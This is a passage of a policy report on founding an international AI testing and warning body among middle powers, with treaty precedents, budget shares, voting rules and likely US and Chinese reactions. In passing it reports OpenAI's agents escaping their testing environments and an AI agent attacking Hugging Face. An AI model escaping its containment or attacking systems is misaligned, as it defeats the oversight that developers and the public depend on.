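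| Landmine treaty | Canada, Austria, Norway and others | 1997 | 40 ratifications; March 1999 | 166 members at its peak, then five exits |
| International Criminal Court | A "like-minded" group that included Canada and Germany | 1998 | 60 ratifications; July 2002 | About 125 members, without the United States, China, Russia or India |
| Trans-Pacific trade pact | Eleven states, including Japan, Canada and Singapore | 2018 | Six ratifications; December 2018 | Britain joined in 2024 |
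| Interim appeal arrangement at the World Trade Organization (WTO) | The EU, Canada, China and 16 others | 2020 | None; April 2020 | Few cases, but more members |
| International Solar Alliance | India and France | 2015–16 | 15 ratifications; December 2017 | More than 100 members |

### Thresholds and reserved seats

The trans-Pacific pact nearly failed because of its entry-into-force threshold. The 2016 text required ratification by states with 85% of the group's GDP, and the United States had about 60%. When Donald Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, the pact could not take effect. The other eleven states suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted, and lowered the threshold to six ratifications. The new version took effect within two years. A superintelligence treaty that needs 20% of the world's population would repeat the same mistake, because India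 could stop it by staying out.

CERN's founders chose a threshold that ensured enough money without giving either of the two largest payers a veto. The UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960) lists the first shares, with Britain and France each owing 23.84%. If either had stayed out, the other eleven states would have covered 76.16% of the budget. Of those eleven, only Greece, with 0.97%, could also have stayed out without the total falling below the threshold.

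The IAEA is the best precedent for giving suppliers a special place. When the Soviet Union responded coolly to the American proposal in 1954, the United States went ahead with seven states that had raw materials or advanced nuclear programmes, according to a United Nations meeting record: Britain, France, Canada, Australia, Belgium, South Africa and Portugal. A wider group of twelve, including the Soviet Union and India, then drafted the statute. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts how Belgium claimed seats for uranium producers, "without whom there would be no Agency". India's delegate warned that a board dominated by industrial countries would create a new "colonial situation".

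On the IAEA's first board of 23, two seats went to uranium producers and ten to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the most advanced in each region. India qualified as the most advanced state in South Asia. The original statute named the four countries that could hold the producer seats: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. The present statute has no producer seats, but it still reserves places for the most advanced states, and the outgoing board selects those states each year.

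An AI institution could reserve a seat for a major chip supplier in the same way. It should define the qualification for the seat and review it regularly, because a seat promised to the Netherlands by name would remain Dutch after ASML lost its lead.

The founders should also write any promise about seats into the founding text. South Africa maintained that the IAEA's drafters had privately agreed to give Africa and the Middle East a second elected seat. Morocco stood for that seat in the first election, in 1957, and lost. Members adopted an amendment in 1961, but it took effect only in 1963, and Ghana and Tunisia attended as non-voting observers in the meantime. Kenya would have good reason to refuse a similar private understanding.

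### A treaty, a loose arrangement or a company

Governments can start a non-binding arrangement quickly and change it without asking their parliaments. The Institute for Law & AI notes that states increasingly extend existing bodies instead of creating new ones, and that American policy has shifted towards non-binding agreements. It warns that proposals modelled on organisations founded decades ago may underestimate these changes.

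The interim appeal arrangement shows how well a loose legal form can work. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body until the body could no longer hear new cases in December 2019. Within five months, nineteen WTO members agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. They needed no new treaty because WTO rules already allowed arbitration and made the results binding. AI testers have no such treaty to rely on, though the EU could give their results some legal effect by accepting them under its AI Act.

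A treaty organisation can hire staff, sign leases and hold confidential files in its own name. Its members are legally obliged to fund it, which helps a ministry defend the payment when budgets are tight. But a treaty doesn't guarantee a strong organisation. The landmine treaty has only a small support unit, which relies on voluntary contributions. During the negotiations, Germany presented verification options to 121 states, but they could not agree on whether the treaty needed detailed checks, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*.

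The founders of a testing body could begin with a memorandum and move to a short treaty once they want common staff and a shared store of secret results.

They could also set up a jointly owned company, as European governments did with Airbus. France and West Germany agreed to build the first Airbus in 1969, after the British government had pulled out. Until 2001 Airbus was a partnership with little capital of its own, so Brookings is only partly right to give much of the credit to Airbus having its own balance sheet. The partners owned the factories and were liable for Airbus's debts, while governments lent them money to develop aircraft, so the partners knew who would pay if an aircraft failed.

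Nobody in Gaia-X, the European cloud project, had that kind of liability, because no member owed customers a working cloud. Its association even admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose dominance had prompted the project.

A company would suit shared hosting of AI models, because hospitals and ministries could pay for the service. Brookings proposes that members get access in proportion to what they contribute, whether money, energy, data or purchasing commitments. That rule would work badly for safety warnings, since a poor member may need them most. A testing body should avoid relying on fees from developers, which would give it a reason to please them. It can learn from Airbus by making one director responsible for delivering each evaluation by a fixed date, with a budget to do it.

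### Assessed or voluntary funding

Voluntary funding makes an institution easier to join. The International Solar Alliance charges no compulsory dues, which helped it attract over 100 members, many of them poor. Voluntary funding also left the alliance heavily dependent on India at the start. When the United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave, the alliance had no compulsory American contribution to replace.

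Foundations could pay for a pilot but probably not for a permanent service. In *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) propose that they fund an interim body that begins work while governments are still negotiating. They estimate that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. The governance grants from those six years would fund Britain's AI Security Institute for little more than a year.

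Assessed dues are more predictable than voluntary contributions, and they make it harder for one donor to buy influence. CERN and the IAEA both suspend the vote of a member that falls about two years behind on its dues. Governments still complain about dues. A British review group recommended in 1985 that the country stay in CERN after 1989 only at a significantly lower cost (Hansard 1985), and Britain did stay.

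Members also check what they get back for their contributions. CERN compares each country's share of supply contracts with its share of the budget, under the rules in its *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*. A testing body would have few contracts to hand out, so governments would probably compete for jobs and test sites instead.

Assessed funding is the better choice for core staff, computing and security. The institution could accept gifts for training, as long as no donor chose which models it tested.

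### Dividing £66 million among eight founders

AISI's reported annual budget of about £66 million (roughly $90 million) is a realistic sum for members to divide. It is less than the $120 million estimated for 200 specialists and their equipment.

CERN divides its costs by net national income, which is what a country's residents earn in a year after subtracting wear on buildings and machines. CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) projects each country's income for 2011 by fitting a straight line to its income for 2007, 2008 and 2009 and extending it. This is done by multiplying the three figures by −7/6, 2/6 and 11/6 and adding the results. German income had fallen in 2009, so CERN assessed Germany on €1.76 trillion, less than it had earned in any of the three years. CERN then converted the results into Swiss francs and calculated each country's share of the total.

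The example below simplifies this by using the International Monetary Fund's 2025 GDP estimates. It applies the 25% cap from CERN's original convention and divides Germany's excess over the cap among the other countries in proportion to their GDP.

| Member | GDP, trillions of dollars | Share | Annual payment | Payment if Germany leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.01 | 25.0% | £16.5m | – |
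| Britain | 3.96 | 23.4% | £15.4m | £16.5m |
| France | 3.36 | 19.9% | £13.1m | £16.5m |
| Canada | 2.28 | 13.5% | £8.9m | £14.0m |
| South Korea | 1.86 | 11.0% | £7.3m | £11.4m |
| Singapore | 0.57 | 3.4% | £2.2m | £3.5m |
| Norway | 0.52 | 3.1% | £2.0m | £3.2m |
| Kenya | 0.14 | 0.8% | £0.5m | £0.9m |

Germany would pay the most despite having little testing expertise. Britain would pay less than a quarter of what it already spends on AISI. Canada would pay about C$16 million, more than the C$10 million a year it promised its own safety institute. Kenya could ask for a discount, citing CERN, which can lower dues for members with low income per person.

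A 20% cap would also work. Germany, Britain and France would each pay £13.2 million, Canada £11.2 million and Singapore £2.8 million.

If the largest payer left, Britain and France would hit the 25% cap, so the five smaller members would have to cover most of the gap. Britain's payment would rise by 7% and France's by 26%, but the other five would each pay 58% more, which might lead one of them to leave too.

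The members could instead suspend the cap, in which case each remaining member would pay a third more and Britain's share would reach 31%. Or they could keep payments as they were and cut the budget to £49.5 million, which would probably mean losing testers. None of these options is attractive, so the founders should prepare for an exit. Adding 5% to everyone's dues for five years would build a reserve of £16.5 million, enough to cover Germany's dues for a year.

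Britain's departure would cost slightly less money but much more expertise, and no formula for dues can insure against that.

The same shares could help determine when the treaty enters into force. If it required ratification by five states that together cover 60% of the budget, it could take effect even if any one founder stayed out, but not if two of Germany, Britain and France did.

### Unanimity or a supermajority

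Unanimity reassures a government that its partners can't commit it to something it opposes, but it also lets one member hold up the rest. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires unanimity to admit new members and to amend the convention. Most other decisions need a simple majority, with one vote per state. Adopting a budget takes two-thirds of those voting, and approving a new programme takes two-thirds of all members.

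Spain's entry into CERN shows how requiring unanimity can delay the admission of new members. CERN's *Spain joins* reports that members had considered a Spanish application by 1956, but the council's president was still collecting their governments' consent in 1960. Spain joined in 1961. The two-thirds vote suggested for admitting later members of an AI body would avoid such a delay.

A supermajority rule doesn't always prevent a small group from blocking a change. The International Criminal Court's statute lets two-thirds of its members adopt an amendment when they can't reach consensus. In July 2025, most states at a meeting on the crime of aggression supported an amendment to widen the court's jurisdiction. A small group led by France, Britain and Canada, with Japan and New Zealand, blocked it, as Opinio Juris' *Crime of Aggression Negotiations Blocked by France, the United Kingdom, and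 Canada* (2025) reports. Several of these states are likely founders of an AI institution. Its treaty could require a vote if members had not reached consensus within, say, sixty days.

Majority voting creates a different problem for the main payers. In the eight-member example, Canada, South Korea, Singapore, Norway and Kenya could outvote Germany, Britain and France, although those three would pay 68% of the budget. A rule used by CERN's finance committee would prevent this. According to the cover of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), a recommendation by the committee can require both a majority of the states voting and at least 51% of all contributions. The AI body could apply both tests to spending and decide other matters by equal votes.

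Releasing a test result to members should not be subject to a vote. If the board could block a warning about a French model, the model's developer would press the French government to get it blocked. The director should have the power to send warnings at once and explain them to the board afterwards.

CERN also lets members choose which programmes to join, and a member generally has no vote on a programme it doesn't pay for. An AI institution could use this rule to add shared hosting later without making every member join. CERN's associate membership is a model for large countries that don't want full membership. According to CERN, India will pay nearly CHF 19 million for 2026 as an associate member and Brazil almost CHF 11 million, both more than Hungary pays as a full member.

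### Where the institution sits

The institution would be easiest to staff in London because AISI is there, but it would look more independent if it were based elsewhere. A host country that pays for the building can help the institution start sooner, as India did for the Solar Alliance, although it may expect influence in return.

The host country has to be legally committed from the start. CERN's convention could not take effect until Switzerland had ratified it, because the laboratory was going to Geneva. The host also has to protect the institution's files. If Britain were the host, for example, its agreement with the institution should stop British police, courts and intelligence agencies from demanding test results that belong to all the members. The founders should settle this before they store anything sensitive. They should also allow two-thirds of the members to move the seat, as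 CERN's rules do.

### Terms for leaving

Easy exit makes joining less frightening, especially for governments that worry about Washington's reaction. The landmine treaty lets a member leave on six months' notice unless it is at war. Between June and August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). In March, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had jointly recommended leaving, so the withdrawals were partly coordinated. A sudden threat or an attractive American offer could likewise lead several members to leave an AI body at once.

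Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. An AI treaty might benefit from a suspension clause that lets a government under pressure stop receiving secret reports for up to a year instead of leaving. The government should still pay its dues during that time, or suspension would become an easy way to leave.

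CERN's rules are stricter. No member could leave during the convention's first seven years, and a state that gives notice must now stay until the end of the next financial year. But the seven years ran from 1954, so states that joined later had little or no minimum commitment. According to CERN's *Spain quits*, the laboratory cut Spain's dues for three years from 1964 but refused a further cut, and Spain left at the end of 1968. It returned in 1983. The laboratory could absorb the loss because Spain was not one of its largest contributors.

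Seven years is a long commitment for a government that doesn't know what AI will look like two years from now. A three-year commitment, counted from the date each member joins, would be easier to accept. Combined with CERN's notice period, this would secure between four and five years of dues from every member, which is long enough to recruit specialists on reasonable contracts. A departing state should also have to return confidential reports and keep their contents secret.

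### How AI differs from the precedents

None of these institutions had to keep up with a technology that changes every few months. The landmine treaty was exceptionally fast. Arms Control Today's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty* reports that it was signed only 14 months after Canada first called for it. It then took another 15 months to enter into force. The first attempt to control atomic energy went much worse. The UN set up a commission in 1946 and dissolved it after its members had spent six years arguing over questions such as what inspectors could see.

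Amendments can be slower still. IAEA members approved a larger board in 1999, but the change had not taken effect by September 2026 because two-thirds of all members must formally accept it. If an AI treaty defined a dangerous model by the computing power used to train it, the definition could be obsolete before anyone corrected it. The treaty should therefore fix only the institution's purpose, dues, voting rules, seat and exit terms. Test methods and reporting categories belong in annexes that two-thirds of the members can change within weeks. CERN treats its financial protocol this way, while changes to its convention need every member's acceptance.

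Private ownership is harder to deal with. CERN owns its accelerators, and its convention requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work, whereas an AI testing body would examine other people's products and keep many of its findings secret. The IAEA is a closer model, since its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" needed for their checks. But the inspected state has agreed to this access and can order the operator of a nuclear plant to let inspectors in. The eight founders could give similar orders to Mistral or Cohere if they passed the necessary laws, but they have no such power over Anthropic, OpenAI or Google in the United States.

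The institution would need contracts with those companies as well as a treaty. A developer could promise access to its models for three years, the same period that members promise to stay, and give the same notice before ending it. The US government could still override the contract with an export-control order, so the founders should not commit their whole budget to testing models that only American companies can provide.

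## How the United States and China may respond

The US government can override a developer's contract, and it also leads a coalition that most of the likely founders of a new institution have already joined. China is setting up its own organisation. The founders would have to deal with both countries and decide in advance how much pressure they could withstand.

### Pax Silica and its conditions

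Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica timeline* (2026). The declaration is not binding. Signatories say they will cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and rely less on vulnerable suppliers, mostly Chinese ones.

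The initiative also has a little money. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department plans three awards of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed chips and minerals through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. None of this work involves testing AI models.

Five of the eight proposed founders (Britain, Germany, Norway, Singapore and South Korea) had signed Pax Silica by the end of the June summit in Washington. (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists most of the members.) France takes part only through the EU, and Canada and Kenya are not members. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes that critics object to Canada's exclusion and call the initiative unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it better placed than other multi-country efforts. One advantage of Canada's exclusion for a founding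 group is that Canada, as convener, would have no Pax Silica commitment to break.

At the June summit, the United States and 34 partners signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. It commits them to "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research on energy and minerals, and wider access to compute, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). They also agreed to explore exporting AI systems together. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, told the summit that governments should not try to build every layer of the technology at home. He instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

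Signatories of the American statement seem willing to support mandatory testing, even though it is hard to reconcile on paper with the statement's promise of light regulation. The UAE and Bahrain signed the statement in June, and in September both signed the call by Finland and Norway for mandatory testing.

The draft State Department letter could cause more trouble. Reuters reported it on 14 August, and Brookings also describes it. It tells the 35 signatories of the June statement that their commitment to Pax Silica rules out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's WAICO, which Kazakhstan had joined as well as signing Pax Silica, but the letter never names China. The letter is undated. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send it, and the department declined to comment.

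Read literally, the letter rules out only initiatives that both duplicate Pax Silica and set expectations that conflict with American ones. A testing and warning service duplicates nothing in Pax Silica. A body that bought chips jointly, or steered public contracts away from American suppliers, would be much harder to defend. The founders could therefore reduce the risk of an American objection through the way they define the institution's job, although a government that wants to object will rarely let the exact wording of its own letter stop it.

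### What the White House objects to

At the UN Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI and said that fast progress at the frontier was no reason to pause (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). He later wrote that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". Donald Trump had used similar language at the UN (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Andy Burnham's plan for a G20 compact on AI safety therefore looks optimistic.

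These statements are about who has authority over AI, and the administration is much less hostile to testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The American testing institute has agreements with five leading developers, and the United States belongs to the international network of testing institutes. An international body that measured models and advised its members would be doing work similar to what Washington already does. If it also licensed models or set binding limits, it would be what Kratsios warned against.

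### The companies' preferred coalition

The heads of the leading American AI developers want international cooperation led by the United States. On 17 June, five days after the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, they had lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian in France. Dario Amodei of Anthropic reportedly proposed cooperation on structured access to frontier models and on trade in chips, with China excluded. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) likens the proposed coalition to a NATO for AI. The lunch was private, and the account of Amodei's remarks comes from one unnamed source.

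OpenAI repeated the idea on 21 September, calling on the United States to lead a coalition on AI standards (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Finland and Norway published their leaders' call the same day.

Altman's forum would do nearly the same work as the testing body that middle powers might found, but the United States would lead it. Developers have reason to prefer their own government, which can already compel them and which buys their products. If Washington took up the offer, the middle powers' institution could lose the developers' cooperation before it had tested anything. Washington has not done so yet, and an administration suspicious of "global governance" may not want to lead such a forum. In the meantime, the founders could offer the companies the impartial analysis Altman asked for.

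An American-led coalition would also have to win over allies who had just seen the US government switch off the models the coalition would be promising to share. Its supporters haven't solved this problem.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement a year later. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists the signatories as China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve other Asian states. By that list, no EU member signed, nor did Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia or the United States. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the UAE probably didn't sign either, since they belong to Pax Silica and Brookings names only Kazakhstan as a member of both groups.

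WAICO has a provisional seat in Shanghai, and Chinese officials call it a platform for cooperation on innovation. Neither MIT Sloan nor Tanner and colleagues report any dues, voting rules or ratification threshold, so it is too early to say whether WAICO will be a working treaty organisation or mainly a Chinese aid programme with a council.

The aid could be substantial. Xi Jinping promised that over five years China would fund 5,000 AI research projects, along with training, seminars and cooperation centres for developing countries. WAICO has little to offer Germany, but an African government might well choose the research money over a body that only warned about bioweapons. The founders therefore need to offer training places to poorer members to compete with WAICO, as well as for fairness.

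In July a Chinese state research academy also launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their AI test methods and benchmarks. China is more open than the United States to international oversight, provided it happens within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Chinese diplomats could object that a middle-power body bypasses the UN, though China's own WAICO isn't a UN body either.

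### The US–China incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. At a summit in Washington in late September, they added a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled the next round of talks for November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official accounts. The White House account calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese account calls it "AI". If the Americans mean only the most powerful systems, China might count a serious accident with an ordinary model as an incident when the United States would not.

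The White House fact sheet does not define an incident either. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). The two governments also plan to exchange good practice on testing. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

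Staffing matters in AI talks between the two governments. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two sides were mismatched in Geneva in May 2024, when the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent mostly political and foreign-policy officials. The article also lists open-source models, chip controls and the inclusion of other countries among the questions the new talks have to settle.

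The last of these matters most to middle powers. If an American AI agent broke into a Canadian hospital system, the arrangement would not require the United States or China to tell Canada. A middle-power alert service would fill that gap. The founders could also cite the channel to defend their institution. Both great powers have now publicly accepted that governments should warn each other about AI incidents and compare how they test models, so they would find it awkward to call the same activities illegitimate when eight other states did them.

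### Chips, models, tariffs and troops

Brookings expects the United States to react in some way even to a carefully framed middle-power effort. Washington could apply several kinds of pressure, which would affect different candidate members.

Chip licence requirements would hurt the UAE most. Its main AI company relies on an exemption that expires in April 2027, so Washington could punish the UAE by not renewing it. Among the eight proposed founders, South Korea is the most exposed, because of its planned frontier programme and its memory makers' factories in China. Brookings suggests that a coalition stockpile advanced chips and keep its software easy to move between suppliers. A testing team could afford this because it needs far fewer chips than a developer, and it could buy them before any dispute began.

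If Washington restricted access to models, Britain's testers would lose the most, as the June order showed. A milder step, tightening the conditions in cloud contracts, would hurt EU members more because they rely heavily on American cloud companies.

Canada is especially vulnerable to tariffs because so much of its trade is with the United States. Washington could also tax imported chips under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. South Korea would suffer most, but American data centre operators need Korean memory chips and would pay part of the cost.

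Security ties are the most serious source of US pressure, especially on Japan and South Korea. American negotiators might only need to mention the new institution in passing during talks about sharing the cost of military bases. Britain and Canada face similar but weaker pressure because they share intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes.

China's options mostly involve trade. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in motors and electronics, in response to American tariffs. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the controls also cut supplies to other countries. New controls would quickly affect Japanese and German manufacturers. A testing body might provoke them if it warned hospitals against a popular Chinese model, especially if it had found nothing wrong with American ones. Running the same published tests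 on both countries' models would reduce that risk and be better science. China could also stop releasing the weights of new models, though it couldn't recall those that members had already downloaded.

The United States has some reason not to take these measures. A tariff fight would be out of proportion to so cheap a body, and most of the measures would also do some harm to American interests. Recent American behaviour is mildly reassuring. In November the United States welcomed Singapore, Britain and Japan into its declaration on AI supply chains, even though Singapore had already signed the September call for mandatory testing and Britain and Japan had signed the Paris text. But neither safety text created an organisation, so this is only weak evidence that the United States would tolerate a new institution.

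Washington would more likely try to divide the group by offering one member privileged access to the next frontier model. The founders should agree beforehand that members may accept such deals but must tell the others, and that no deal may stop a member from sharing incident reports. Britain already has several separate deals, so it wouldn't sign an agreement that banned them.

### Four possible answers

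The founders could invite the United States and China from the start. The best argument for doing so is that only the American and Chinese governments can order the leading developers to cooperate. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the support of both the United States and the Soviet Union, and it gained inspectors with real authority. An invitation also requires little of the founders, and a government that has refused one can't easily complain of exclusion.

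If the United States and China accepted, any rule that let them shape the text would allow each to remove whatever it disliked, and the institution could end up with terms like those of the New Delhi declaration. Confidential testing would also suffer, because no American company would hand over an unreleased model if Chinese officials could read the report, and Chinese developers would likewise object to American officials reading theirs.

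Starting without the United States and China but leaving seats open for them avoids that delay. Advocates can argue that the founders get to write the rules while the group is small, and that a working service with a track record is easier to join than a proposal. Several earlier institutions started without a great power. Open seats would also show that the group is not an alliance against anyone. But to take them, both powers should have to meet the same security rules as Kenya, accept the existing voting system and disclose their stakes in developers. The American testing institute could join exercises on methods from the beginning, as it already can in the international network.

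The United States and China may never take seats left open for them, and neither has joined the International Criminal Court or the landmine treaty. The founding members have to want the institution even if neither country ever joins.

A third possibility is to confine the body to tasks that neither power opposes. Prompt warnings, assessment before deployment, and the exchange of testing practice are already on the agenda of the US–China talks. Xinhua reports that at the Security Council Amodei also suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This approach would give Japan and South Korea political cover. Officials in Tokyo, for example, could truthfully tell Washington that they had joined only in work the United States was also doing with China.

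But if this limit were permanent, both powers would have a veto without having a seat. If a new administration decided that publishing test results was a form of "global governance", the institution would have to stop publishing them. The limit should go in the first work programme, where two-thirds of the members could change it, rather than in the treaty.

The last answer is to work inside an existing structure, which is the cheapest option and the hardest to attack as duplicative. Japan prefers it, and the international network already includes the United States. Pax Silica has momentum and includes most of the relevant suppliers. A testing group within it could argue for shared access to models. American officials would have some reason to listen to that group, since even a supporter such as Ryan Fedasiuk warns in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune that Washington will provoke a backlash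 if it treats its partners as vassals.

The network is well suited to joint exercises but has no treaty, common budget or confidential store of results. Pax Silica would be unsuitable for an independent tester because the State Department coordinates it and the models most in need of testing are American. WAICO would be similarly unsuitable for testing Chinese models, and a member that joined it could lose its place in Pax Silica. Brookings recommends working inside Pax Silica where interests coincide and alongside it where members need their own capacity. Model testing is clearly a case for working alongside it.

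The best approach seems to be for the eight founders to start without the United States and China, publish conditions for joining, and limit the first programme to warnings and testing. They could then begin soon, and Washington would have little to object to. Meanwhile, the international network could keep developing methods that both the institution and the Americans use. This approach would stop working if the founders instead chose joint procurement, which would target American companies, or limits on superintelligence, which would target American strategy.

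### Governing frontier AI without the leaders

Critics can fairly object that a body without the United States and China cannot govern frontier AI, because nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries. The institution could not inspect a data centre in Texas, stop a training run in Hangzhou or see an unreleased model unless its developer agreed. Some of the worst risks also arise before a company sells anything, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from its testing environments.

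The usual reply is that the body could still test models, warn its members, set conditions for access to their markets and prepare terms that the United States and China might accept later. Some of these claims are stronger than others.

The claims about testing open-weight models and passing on users' warnings are the most secure, because neither task needs a developer's permission. But users would not see the early warning signs that appear inside a laboratory.

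Members could press developers to accept testing by making it a condition of selling in their markets. The eight founders produce about 15% of the world's economic output, and with Japan and the rest of the EU the share would be about 30%. Few developers would give up markets of that size to avoid a test. But these conditions would apply only to products that are sold, so they would give the institution no power over a company that kept its strongest model for its own research.

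The hope that Washington and Beijing will later adopt the institution's terms is the most speculative part of the reply. They might prefer to write their own. But they have agreed to report incidents to each other without publishing a definition of an incident, and Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for such a definition and a shared reporting system. Eight governments that had spent a year grading real incidents would have a tested scale to offer. It is also much easier for a proud government to borrow a technical definition than to join somebody else's organisation.

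The objection therefore holds for the development of frontier AI but mostly not for its use. A middle-power institution could help members decide which AI systems to allow in their hospitals and power grids, and it could alert them to accidents sooner. It could not stop developers in the United States or China from building dangerous systems. The founders should describe it as a testing and warning service, which is accurate and would attract less hostility from a White House that objects to the word "governance".

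## The steps from joint statement to working organisation

Governments have issued joint statements on AI safety since 2023 without founding a permanent body to act on them. The record of the AI summits shows why this failed, and the founders of a testing and warning service could avoid most of the same problems.

### Why the AI summits left no institution behind

Britain was worried about dangerous models and called the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. France wanted investment and renamed the series the AI Action Summit in 2025. India wanted AI to serve development and made it the AI Impact Summit in 2026. Any of these aims could fill a good summit, but each new host reconsidered what the series was for. The New Delhi declaration no longer contained the words "AI safety".

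When companies failed to publish the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, no official was responsible for following up. The leaders who had secured the promises also soon lost power. By the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, Rishi Sunak, the host at Bletchley, had lost an election, and South Korea's parliament had impeached Yoon Suk Yeol, who co-hosted the Seoul summit.

The summits had no common budget either, because each host paid only for its own. Switzerland, the next host, plans to spend nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what Britain's AISI spends in a year, and it pays for an event whose staff will have other jobs a few months later.

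The summits are also getting further apart. Seoul came about six months after Bletchley, Paris nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi.

Some of what the summits started did survive. The network of AI security institutes grew out of Seoul, the International AI Safety Report came out of Bletchley, and Paris launched Current AI, the fund for public-interest AI. Each had an organisation with paid staff behind it. The companies' Seoul commitments survive mainly as a reference, and the Paris Call of November 2026 cites them as groundwork. AI Safety Connect, a private group, has also supplied some continuity by meeting at every summit and every autumn at the UN General Assembly. According to Digital Watch, it does so because its organisers wanted "a faster tempo" than the summits offered.

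### The openings at the end of 2026

France used its September 2026 presidency of the UN Security Council to convene ministers on frontier AI on the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would make it a matter of international security and therefore within the Council's remit. The meeting will not found an institution, because it was a briefing and the United States and China can both veto anything the Council might do next.

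But the briefing did produce some practical requests. Xinhua reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested making companies share the full record of what an AI agent did. An agent had attacked his own company in July, so he knew what investigators need.

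Two months later, on 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The summit's Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

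António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, used the occasion to ask for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't yet do these things, according to allAfrica (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) report that he wants it within a year. The request is not binding, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be there to press for it.

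António Guterres's successor as UN secretary-general is due to start on 1 January 2027. Seven candidates were running in September (Council on Foreign Relations, *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*), but governments had still not settled on one by mid-November (Kossaify, 2026, *Why the world is still waiting for its next UN secretary-general*). The UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Security Council can't agree (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*). Whoever gets the job will need American and Chinese consent, which is a weak position for someone asked to champion a framework the White House dislikes.

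The new Secretary-General will also inherit several other AI projects. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists four that Guterres announced in July, including a global fund for AI and a pledge on child safety. The one-year request could easily be given lower priority than these projects.

The next AI summit takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Switzerland will host it with the International Telecommunication Union and other UN partners, as ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) reports. Fabiola Gianotti, who leads the preparations, is well qualified to host the founders because she used to run CERN, which has assessed dues and a governing council.

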